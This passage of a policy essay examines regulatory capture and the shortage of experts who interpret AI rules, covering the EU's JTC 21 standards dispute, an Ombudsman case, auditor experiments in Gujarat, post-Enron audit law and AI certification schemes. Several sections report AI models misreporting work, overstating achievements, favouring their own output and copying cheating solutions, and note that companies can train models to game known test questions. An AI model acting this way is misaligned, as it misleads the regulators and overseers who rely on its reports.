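But the shift never happened, so this was at most a failed attempt at capture. Members of JTC 21 objected and agreed to go through the international standard line by line, keeping only what fitted the Act. The Commission also assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17.

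The dispute delayed work on the quality management standard by more than a year, and some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that big companies wanted delays. The EU gave missing standards as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems, so a company could gain a lot from a delay. However, the members who resisted ISO/IEC 42001 also prolonged the dispute, and nobody has produced evidence that a company deliberately stalled the work.

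The attempt failed because some of the people involved understood both the technical standard and the law. According to the expert who sat on both committees, nobody had challenged the definition at international level until it came up in the European work. The Commission also had officials who could check the drafts. In February 2025 about a dozen of them reviewed all the draft standards, using a checklist that covers, for example, whether a test is reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. Seven officials are registered as observers on the committee. Five come from the AI Office's Regulation and Compliance unit, which also enforces the Act, so their work on standards leaves them less time for companies' reports.

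### The Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the committee in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest.

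The European Commission replied that such a rule would exclude anyone whose company provides AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest but a poor one against disclosing them. On disclosure, the Commission said that CEN and CENELEC were private bodies and that releasing drafting documents would harm their commercial interests.

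The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not immediately satisfied. In a letter of April 2026, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the EU's Court of Justice had recognised a public right to see finished harmonised standards but had not ruled on whether this right extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

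The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. Her office announced the outcome under the title *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

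Anjinho's decision concerns how well the Commission supervised the process. She did not rule on whether companies had weakened any standard, so the question of capture remains open. Publishing minutes and affiliations would let outsiders compare each draft with the comments on it and see whose requests succeeded. Some experts might speak less freely if their names were public, but publishing only their employers would reduce that problem.

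The law may change. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) describes a Commission proposal for a new regulation on European standards that includes transparency and inclusivity requirements. Adach's organisation, OpenForum Europe, has long lobbied for changes to the system and welcomes the proposal.

### What American policy experts reported

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study associated with the research organisation RAND. They asked which outcomes would count as capture in American AI policy and how companies try to bring them about. The experts worried mostly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others.

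| Channel of influence | What companies do | Experts who mentioned it, out of 17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Influence which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby for or against particular policies | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, for example by funding them | 10 |
| Information management | Control what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefit from policymakers' admiration | 7 |
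| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |

Each form of influence that Stigler, Wagner and Kwak described has some counterpart in the table. But the table counts only how many experts raised each channel. An expert who mentioned lobbying may have thought it common but ineffective, and one who left out cultural capture may not have noticed it. Seventeen experts are also too few to represent the field.

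Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the study is evidence that companies act to influence policy. It doesn't trace a particular rule from a stronger version to a later, weaker one, which would require documents as well as interviews.

### The case for company experts

Mueller and Yoo defend private standards as the best realistic way to govern AI, while accepting that companies may capture them. They argue that regulators are unlikely ever to know as much as the industry, where the people who build and run AI systems have seen how they fail. They cite salaries of up to $800,000 for new AI PhDs and point out that a few generalists can't cover every use of the technology.

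Mueller and Yoo also object to comparing private standards with an ideal regulator. Big companies lobby legislatures and dominate public comments on agencies' rules too, so moving standard-setting into government wouldn't remove their influence. They think the threat of corporate dominance in standards bodies may be "somewhat exaggerated", because chipmakers, cloud providers, model developers and app makers want different things. A company that moved to a more lenient body would also risk a public backlash and stricter regulation.

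The point about expertise is convincing, and a JTC 21 without company engineers would probably write tests that don't work. Rivalry between companies is a less reliable safeguard. An app maker may well want strict tests for the models it rents, because then it has less to check itself. But hardly any company gains from a demanding requirement that applies to all of them, so a chipmaker and a model developer may both oppose one.

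A backlash also requires people to notice that a standard is weak. Mueller and Yoo themselves warn that less technical participants may not detect design choices that favour the industry. They are also mainly defending voluntary standards that compete with each other. A harmonised standard gives companies a legal advantage that rival standards can't, so a weak harmonised standard is harder to replace.

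People who move between industry and government raise a similar question, and the evidence from other fields is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Like AI interpreters, patent examiners make technical judgements that outsiders rarely check. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined firms defending its targets had generally been tougher than their colleagues. Being tough presumably helped them show future employers their skill.

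The difference may be how visible the work is. A law firm can see whether a government lawyer won a difficult case. A patent examiner can help a future employer by approving a doubtful application, and few people will ever review the decision. An official who decides that a company's biological tests were adequate is more like the examiner.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants must hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

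Working with the regulator, they took 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under a new system for two years. The other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
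- In the second year, auditors whose figures were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust from chimneys, when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. They knew how to measure dust, so a lack of skill can't explain their false readings elsewhere.

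The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, a modest drop relative to how much plants normally differ. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator could shut a plant down but tended to punish only extreme violations. Better audits thus reduced pollution partly because they were read by a regulator with the power to punish plants.

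This is much stronger evidence than anything about JTC 21. The public interest was a legal limit on dust, and the researchers could measure the shift away from it and see what happened when plants lost control over their auditors. But all the changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the higher fees or the rechecks. Some auditors under the old system may have invented figures because the plant paid too little for real measurements, without anyone asking them to lie.

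New York's published audits of hiring software also looked suspiciously good, but nobody systematically repeated them, so nobody knows how many were wrong.

### What American law separated after Enron

Publicly traded American companies also pay their own auditors. In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. An Andersen partner who objected to Enron's accounts therefore risked losing the firm about $52 million in fees. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002, after both companies collapsed.

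| What the Act separated | How | What it left in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditing and consulting | An auditor may not sell a client certain services, such as bookkeeping or designing its financial systems | Tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves |
| The company's managers and its auditor | A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor | The company's money still pays the fee |
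| The lead auditor and the client | The lead partner has to hand over after five years | The firm can keep the client indefinitely |
| Audit staff and senior jobs at the client | A firm may not audit a company whose finance chief worked on its audit within the past year | Staff can move after a year |
| Auditors and their supervision | A new oversight board inspects audit firms | Inspectors can go to work for the firms |

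Without the ban on consulting, an auditor could end up judging an accounting system it had designed, and one that earned large consulting fees would have more to lose by upsetting the client. Researchers disagreed about how much harm such consulting had done. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002), in *The Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought a lot of other services from their auditors. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no sign that these fees made auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail.

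The last row of the table mattered in the case of KPMG, an accounting firm that hired people from the oversight board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. One of its sources still worked at the board and was looking for a job at KPMG. The firm revised some of its work before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty. The case closely fits Stigler's description, and it happened under the rules Congress wrote to prevent another Enron.

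Unlike the Gujarat experiment, the 2002 Act let companies keep choosing and paying their own auditors, though independent directors now make the choice. The Act also didn't apply to a randomly chosen group of companies, so it is harder to tell how much it improved audits.

### How much of this applies to AI audits

An AI company that hires an auditor today is in much the same position as a Gujarat plant under the old system, because it can choose the auditor and agree on the fee. The White House Accord doesn't define what independence requires, and some people who audit AI also advise their clients. But the AI industry differs from Gujarat's factories in ways that affect which reforms would work.

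It has very few companies, so a single client may provide a large part of an auditor's income. Suppose an auditor expects an AI company to pay it $2 million a year for the next five years, and thinks that a harsh report would raise its risk of losing the contract by 40 percentage points:

expected cost of a harsh report = 0.4 × $10 million = $4 million

To outweigh that cost, the penalty would have to exceed $80 million if rechecks caught a false report 5% of the time, but only $8 million if they caught it half the time. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores conscience and reputation, which keep many auditors honest. Another approach is to assign auditors centrally, so that companies couldn't threaten to drop them.

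Random assignment needs several qualified auditors to choose from, however. Suppose only four firms can competently judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and two of them have already advised the company on its tests. A strict ban on firms auditing companies they have advised would leave two, and one of those may be busy. A ban would still be worthwhile for a firm that designed the company's controls, but disclosure might be enough for one that only ran a short workshop.

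The shortage also gives good auditors some power. If only four firms are competent, a company that drops one because of a harsh report has only three to replace it with, and people will ask why it switched. Auditors lose this power if the company can hire a firm that doesn't understand the subject and still call the result an independent audit.

One firm can also have several roles. Ernst & Young has staff on JTC 21 and AI companies among its clients, and the Commission used to pay it to assess draft standards in other fields. If the same arrangement had applied to AI, the firm could have helped write a standard, judged whether it was good enough, and then sold advice on how to follow it. The Commission told the campaigners that Ernst & Young would not assess the AI standards. It decided to use its own staff instead, which it could do only because it had people able to read the standards.

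Paying auditors from a central fund would not make them independent if they still needed the company's permission to see the evidence. An auditor who hopes to get the raw logs again next year has a reason to be agreeable. METR, for example, had to accept Anthropic's redactions to its public report. In Gujarat, a regulator with legal powers over the plants backed the audits, whereas an AI auditor whose access comes from a contract can see only what the company agreed to show. Any change in who pays would therefore have to include legal rights to evidence.

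Rechecking could be easier for AI than for factories in one respect. A chimney's emissions change from day to day, so a second reading a week later may differ even if the first auditor was honest. But a company can keep an exact copy of a model, and a second team can run the same test on it months later. The company would also have to preserve the surrounding software and give the second team as much computing power and time as the first.

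The engineers in Gujarat could also compare an auditor's dust reading with a second one and see when the auditor's was far too low. A second team can similarly recheck compliance with an AI rule that lets a test environment connect only to approved addresses, because the team either finds another connection or doesn't. If a rule requires only that a company's tests be "adequate", two honest auditors may reach opposite conclusions, so a false report will look like a difference of opinion.

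## Ways to add interpreters or need fewer of them

Replacing "adequate" in a rule with a named test and a passing score reduces the need for interpreters, because two honest auditors will agree more often. Other remedies add interpreters by bringing specialists into government, licensing private auditors or giving some of the work to AI systems.

### More precise rules and shared tests

Precise rules reduce the need for skilled interpreters by settling decisive questions that the texts would otherwise leave open. A few experts settle each question once, and the people who apply the rule afterwards need less skill.

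How much expert time a shared test saves depends on how many companies the rule covers. Suppose, using invented figures, that eight experts each spend 50 working days writing a shared test for biological risk, 400 days in all, and that auditors would otherwise need 40 days per company to devise their own. The shared test would save 200 days if the rule covered 15 companies, but would take 200 extra days if it covered only five. Even with five companies the test might be worth writing, because outsiders could compare the results, and it becomes more worthwhile each year it stays in use.

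A test written into law may not stay in use for long. Green (2026), in *Why "AI regulation" is the wrong frame*, argues that if the British Parliament tried to regulate AI, it would produce rules that were either too abstract to enforce or out of date before they became law. He points to the EU's AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. But legislators can also put a general duty in the law and leave the tests to a document that is easier to revise, as the EU did with its Code of Practice. Somebody then has to notice when a test has become too easy, which takes more skill than running it.

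Companies can also game a precise test. Developers sometimes train AI models for a particular benchmark, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI. A company that knew all 500 questions in a weapons test could train its model to refuse exactly those. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. One way is to publish the method and the passing score but keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. The experts who wrote the first set would then have to keep writing more.

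A precise test helps only if the rule also defines precisely who must run it. New York's formula for bias was exact, but employers could avoid the calculation by deciding that their software did not "substantially" assist a decision.

### More specialists in government

Governments can pay specialists more, share them between agencies or borrow them from elsewhere. These remedies assume that the organisations applying the rules lack people with the right skills. They mostly move existing experts around, so regulators may be hiring people whom universities or auditors also need.

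Higher pay would cost little. Raising the AI Office's top technical salary to the UK institute's level would cost about $66,000 a year per person, or about $2.4 million for all 36 people in the AI Safety unit. Making an exception to the EU's official salary grades would be harder, especially since the Office's lawyers could reasonably ask for one too.

Not every agency can copy the AI Security Institute. Green points out that Britain's existing regulators, such as Ofcom for communications and the Information Commissioner's Office for privacy, have to oversee AI without the institute's novelty or its partial freedom from civil service pay scales. He proposes a unit to support them all in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government. The unit would develop a common method for assessing AI's effects, and regulators could send AI systems to a shared testing facility.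 Green runs a small think tank, and his unit is still a proposal, so there are no results to judge.

Sharing specialists makes most sense when each agency needs them only occasionally. If five regulators each need a biologist for 40 days a year, one shared biologist can do the work in 200 days, while five separate ones would be idle most of the year. But if a faulty model caused trouble in hospitals, banks and broadcasting in the same week, the regulators of all three would need her at once. Each regulator would also need someone who knew when to call her.

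Green's plan includes placing engineers from AI companies and the UK institute in regulators for 12 months. They would train permanent staff but not write policy. This could work quickly, but von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later took jobs in industry became more supportive of it during their final year in office. Engineers on 12-month placements would always be in their final year, but they would have far less power than commissioners, so the finding may not apply to them. Still, a regulator could reduce the risk by letting company engineers teach and asking academics to judge the companies' tests. The academics would have to disclose any funding from AI companies.

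Von Knebel also warns that borrowed expertise can leave a regulator more dependent if its own staff learn nothing. To check whether they have learned, the regulator could have permanent staff review a report without help in the last month of the placement, while there is still time to correct their mistakes.

Expert panels are quicker and cheaper to set up, but their membership can skew the advice. Von Knebel cites the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had four ethicists among its 52 members. The group dropped proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens in favour of what industry representatives called a "positive vision". Officials can also ignore a panel's advice. One safeguard is to publish a table of the comments received on a proposed rule, with reasons for accepting or rejecting each one, as Peru's telecoms and energy regulators do. A panel can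 tell a regulator whether a test is well designed, but part-time advisers are unlikely to read thousands of pages of logs.

### Licensing auditors and checking their work

Accreditation addresses the worry that borrowed interpreters will be less skilled or less independent. An official or professional body confirms that a firm is competent. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors of the most advanced AI, with tiers and specialist endorsements. For example, a firm in the lowest tier might check whether a company followed its written procedures, while a firm in a higher tier could examine training records and try to break into test environments. A firm endorsed only in cybersecurity would need a partner to judge a test about biological weapons.

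ISACA, a professional association for auditors of computer systems, already offers something close to an endorsement. Its certificate in AI auditing covers governance and risk, how AI systems operate, and auditing techniques. People who hold certain qualifications in accounting, internal audit or systems audit can take it, according to Datacentre Solutions' *ISACA launches 'groundbreaking' advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) Certification*. This is a sensible way to teach auditors about AI. But an engineer who has tested models for five years and never qualified as an auditor would need another route, and her skills are probably harder to find than an auditor's.

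Accreditation shows that a firm was competent when it applied, so someone also has to check its later audits. Brundage and colleagues want this done by a non-profit body that uses government-approved standards and can withdraw a firm's accreditation. Their model is the board that Congress created after Enron to inspect the auditors of public companies. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the board's inspections for 2025 found significantly fewer cases of auditors lacking enough evidence for their opinions than in 2024. That may reflect better auditing, or inspectors may have looked at easier cases or become more lenient. Some auditors were still signing opinions without enough evidence more than 20 years after the board began.

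The board supervised a profession that already existed. New York created the first American licence for public accountants in 1896, Congress required audits of companies selling shares to the public in the 1930s, and the oversight board followed in 2002. AI auditing doesn't have to take a century to develop, because it can borrow from accounting and cybersecurity. In September 2024, the American accreditation body ANAB first accredited a firm to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the EU found unsuitable for Article 17. It accredited Sensiba, an accounting firm, the following May. Existing audit firms can evidently add a new service within a year or two, although checking how a company manages its AI is easier than judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

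Strict entry rules could make the shortage worse. Von Knebel describes how the big credit rating agencies lobbied for an official American designation that was hard for new competitors to obtain. The designation left a few firms in control of the market, which he says contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Requiring auditors to have three years' experience of auditing advanced AI would similarly leave the market to a few firms, since hardly anyone has that experience.

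A new firm could instead start with provisional accreditation and do its first audits under supervision. Brundage and colleagues also recommend legal protection for people who test models in good faith and follow established practices. Newcomers could then build a record without fearing a lawsuit. The paper also suggests that companies, charities, investors and insurers pay for published checks on the quality of audits. This funding could begin without a new law.

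### Private certification from AICPA and AIUC

Accountants are already selling a way to check AI products. In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main US body, announced a joint service with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI. Desai explains that the service combines two existing products, a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant checks a company's controls over its information systems, and AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, which are programs that can take actions such as sending emails or issuing refunds.

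According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC-1 replaces general principles with more than 50 controls on safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Certification involves thousands of attempts to make the agent misbehave, using scenarios based on real incidents. AIUC repeats technical tests every quarter, and an accredited auditor reviews the evidence once a year.

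The testers might try to trick a customer-service agent into refunding an order that nobody placed. The SOC 2 accountant would ask who at the company can raise the agent's refund limit and whether the system records each change. A fault in either the agent or these controls could cost the company the same money, so both checks are useful.

The service addresses two of the premises, because it makes vague texts more specific and can draw on a large existing workforce of accountants. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit firms and holds an AIUC-1 certificate, says the standard puts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 into practice. NIST issues no certificate, so an AIUC-1 certificate may help a buyer who wants more than the seller's word.

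Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the two organisations describe their service as the first comprehensive, independent review of the "business risk" from AI systems and agents. Most safety rules cover a wider range of risks. An agent that profitably manipulated customers, for example, might pose little risk to the business using it unless someone sued. Because the certificate is for a product, it also can't show whether the developer of the underlying model tested whether that model could help someone make biological weapons.

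AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance, roles that auditors of public companies would have to keep apart. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before 2008, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that its insurance business gives it a reason to be careful, because it would lose money if a certified agent caused harm. This argument holds for harms the insurance covers. If a customer buys the certificate without a policy, or the harm falls on people the policy doesn't cover, AIUC loses only some of its reputation.

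Other participants have mixed roles too. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, is a named contributor to the paper by Brundage and colleagues, which recommends more auditing. KPMG obtained a certificate for its own AI agent and is joining the group of more than 250 corporate security leaders that helps shape the standard. PwC UK (2025) sells both independent assurance of AI controls and advice on managing AI risks, and describes the two as distinct. Clients should check that their auditors did not help design the controls being audited.

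Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The seller chooses which agent to certify and which auditor to hire, and may satisfy some of the controls on safety and society with documents alone. He tells buyers to check which tools, data and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. A procurement officer can ask those questions with fairly little training, but may need more to understand the answers.

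Updating the standard quickly also gives outsiders less time to object to changes. AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter, so it can respond to new attacks within months. AICPA is also revising the criteria for SOC 2, but the public has until 15 January 2027 to comment on a draft released in October, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). This slower process gives attackers longer to exploit any gaps.

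Nobody appears to have published an independent study of whether certified agents cause less harm than uncertified ones. AIUC's insurance claims might eventually provide the data, if the company lets researchers see them.

### AI systems as interpreters

If software could interpret rules well, the premise that nothing can soon replace scarce experts would be false. Some firms are already trying to use it this way. Gaetano (2026), in *Cherry Hill Advisory debuts AI agent-led EQAs*, reports that an American firm is selling outside reviews of companies' internal audit departments (external quality assessments, or EQAs) by a team of mostly AI agents.

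AIReg-Bench is still the most direct evidence on AI rules. The best model it tested usually came within one point of the legal experts on a five-point scale, but one point could separate a system that a regulator investigates from one that it ignores. The tested models date from 2025, though, and today's are much better.

Epoch AI ran more recent tests, though they concern research and design, not compliance. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues gave leading models real tasks from their own workplace and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement.

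In one case, GPT-6 Astra made the kind of mistake that an interpreter of safety tests has to catch. It ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If a company made that mistake in a test of dangerous capabilities, the model would look safer than it was, and an AI reviewer that made the same mistake would approve the report.

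Epoch AI tested six newer models in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee, including the two that score highest on Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities. AI models also tend to favour their own output when judging, so a regulator shouldn't let a model decide whether its own review of a report is better than a specialist's. The same bias might appear if a company used a model to write its risk report and the regulator used the same model to assess it, but nobody seems to have tested this.

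AI systems can also overstate what they have achieved. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

These results justify keeping a competent checker, but they are weak evidence that the models will stay at this level. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that work. Compliance work may change in the same way, one task at a time. A model could soon be trusted to check that a company's report contains every item on a list, while a person still decides whether the company's hacking test was realistic.

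### When the company under review made the model

If the AI Office used Claude to read Anthropic's safety reports, Anthropic would be supplying the interpreter of its own conduct. This would be a problem even if nobody suspected the company of training Claude to favour it. The Office would have no easy way to rule out a bias, Anthropic could change or withdraw the model, and Anthropic's servers might hold a record of the Office's questions.

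The Office could use several companies' models instead. If three models each miss 10% of broken tests and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same broken test one time in 1,000. But if they learned from similar material and make the same mistakes, that could rise to as much as one in ten. A rival's model might also be biased against Anthropic.

There is some evidence that different models go wrong together. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026), Harvard researcher Sumer Vaid studied 20,111 agents from six leading models and found that 94% of the coding agents that saw an accepted cheating solution copied one. Reading safety reports is a different task, but it would be wise to have each model reach its conclusion before it sees the others'.

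Open-weight models, which anyone can download, solve more of the problem. A regulator can run one on its own computers, so the developer can't see the questions or change the model halfway through a case. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model is about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models were six or seven months earlier. It might therefore overlook an attack that the company's newest model could carry out. The regulator would also need enough computing power to run it. And if the company under review released the open-weight model, the model could still be biased.

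People can recheck a random sample of the models' work. If a model reads 1,000 test reports and wrongly approves 20, a specialist who rechecks 50 at random has about a 36% chance of missing every mistake (0.98^50). She would have to recheck about 150 to bring that below 5%, which is still far less work than reading all 1,000. These figures hold only if she recognises every faulty report she rechecks, so the regulator still needs specialists, even if it needs fewer of them.

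AI could also help with access to evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest using it to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive for auditors to see directly, such as the data Anthropic redacted from METR's public report. The auditor would need to control the model, or at least test it first on documents with known problems, because otherwise the company would be choosing what the auditor learned.

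### How soon each remedy could work

| Remedy | When it could start to help | What could hold it up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems as first readers | Now | Too few people able to check them |
| Certification of AI agents | Now, for buyers of those products | Narrow scope, chosen by the seller |
| Expert panels | Within months | Officials who ignore the advice |
| Shared tests | In about a year | Drafting disputes, and tests that go out of date |
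| Better pay and shared teams | In one to three years | Pay rules and slow hiring |
| Accreditation of auditors | In one to three years | Too few experienced people to accredit |
| An oversight board | In several years | Legislation, and finding inspectors |

These are rough estimates. The estimate for shared tests assumes that drafting takes about as long as it did for the EU Code, just over nine months from opening session to final text. The one for better pay is based on the UK institute, which reached about 250 staff within two years of its founding. A government in a hurry could move faster, and a dispute like the one over the word "risk" could add a year.

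The remedies draw on the same people. If about 150 people audited the most advanced AI, an oversight board with 20 inspectors and a drafting group of eight would take almost a fifth of them. Governments could lose fewer auditors by asking working auditors to write the tests, but then auditors would be setting the terms of their own work.

Measures against capture can also make hiring harder. Von Knebel notes that requiring officials to wait before moving from a regulator to industry may put off good applicants, because it limits their later careers. A government could pay officials during the wait, or require it only for jobs at companies whose cases they had handled.

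Frequent changes to a test make it harder to game, but they also make it harder to compare a model tested in March with one tested in September. Testers could run the old and new versions side by side for a while, at roughly twice the cost.

AI could eventually worsen the shortage of experts it was meant to relieve. Junior reviewers learn to recognise a broken test by reading many ordinary reports, which is also the work a regulator would give to a model first. If the regulator stopped hiring juniors, it might have nobody able to check the model once its senior specialists retired. To avoid this, the regulator could have juniors recheck the random samples, with a specialist reviewing some of their work. This would be slower than having the specialist do all the rechecking, but more people would learn to do it.
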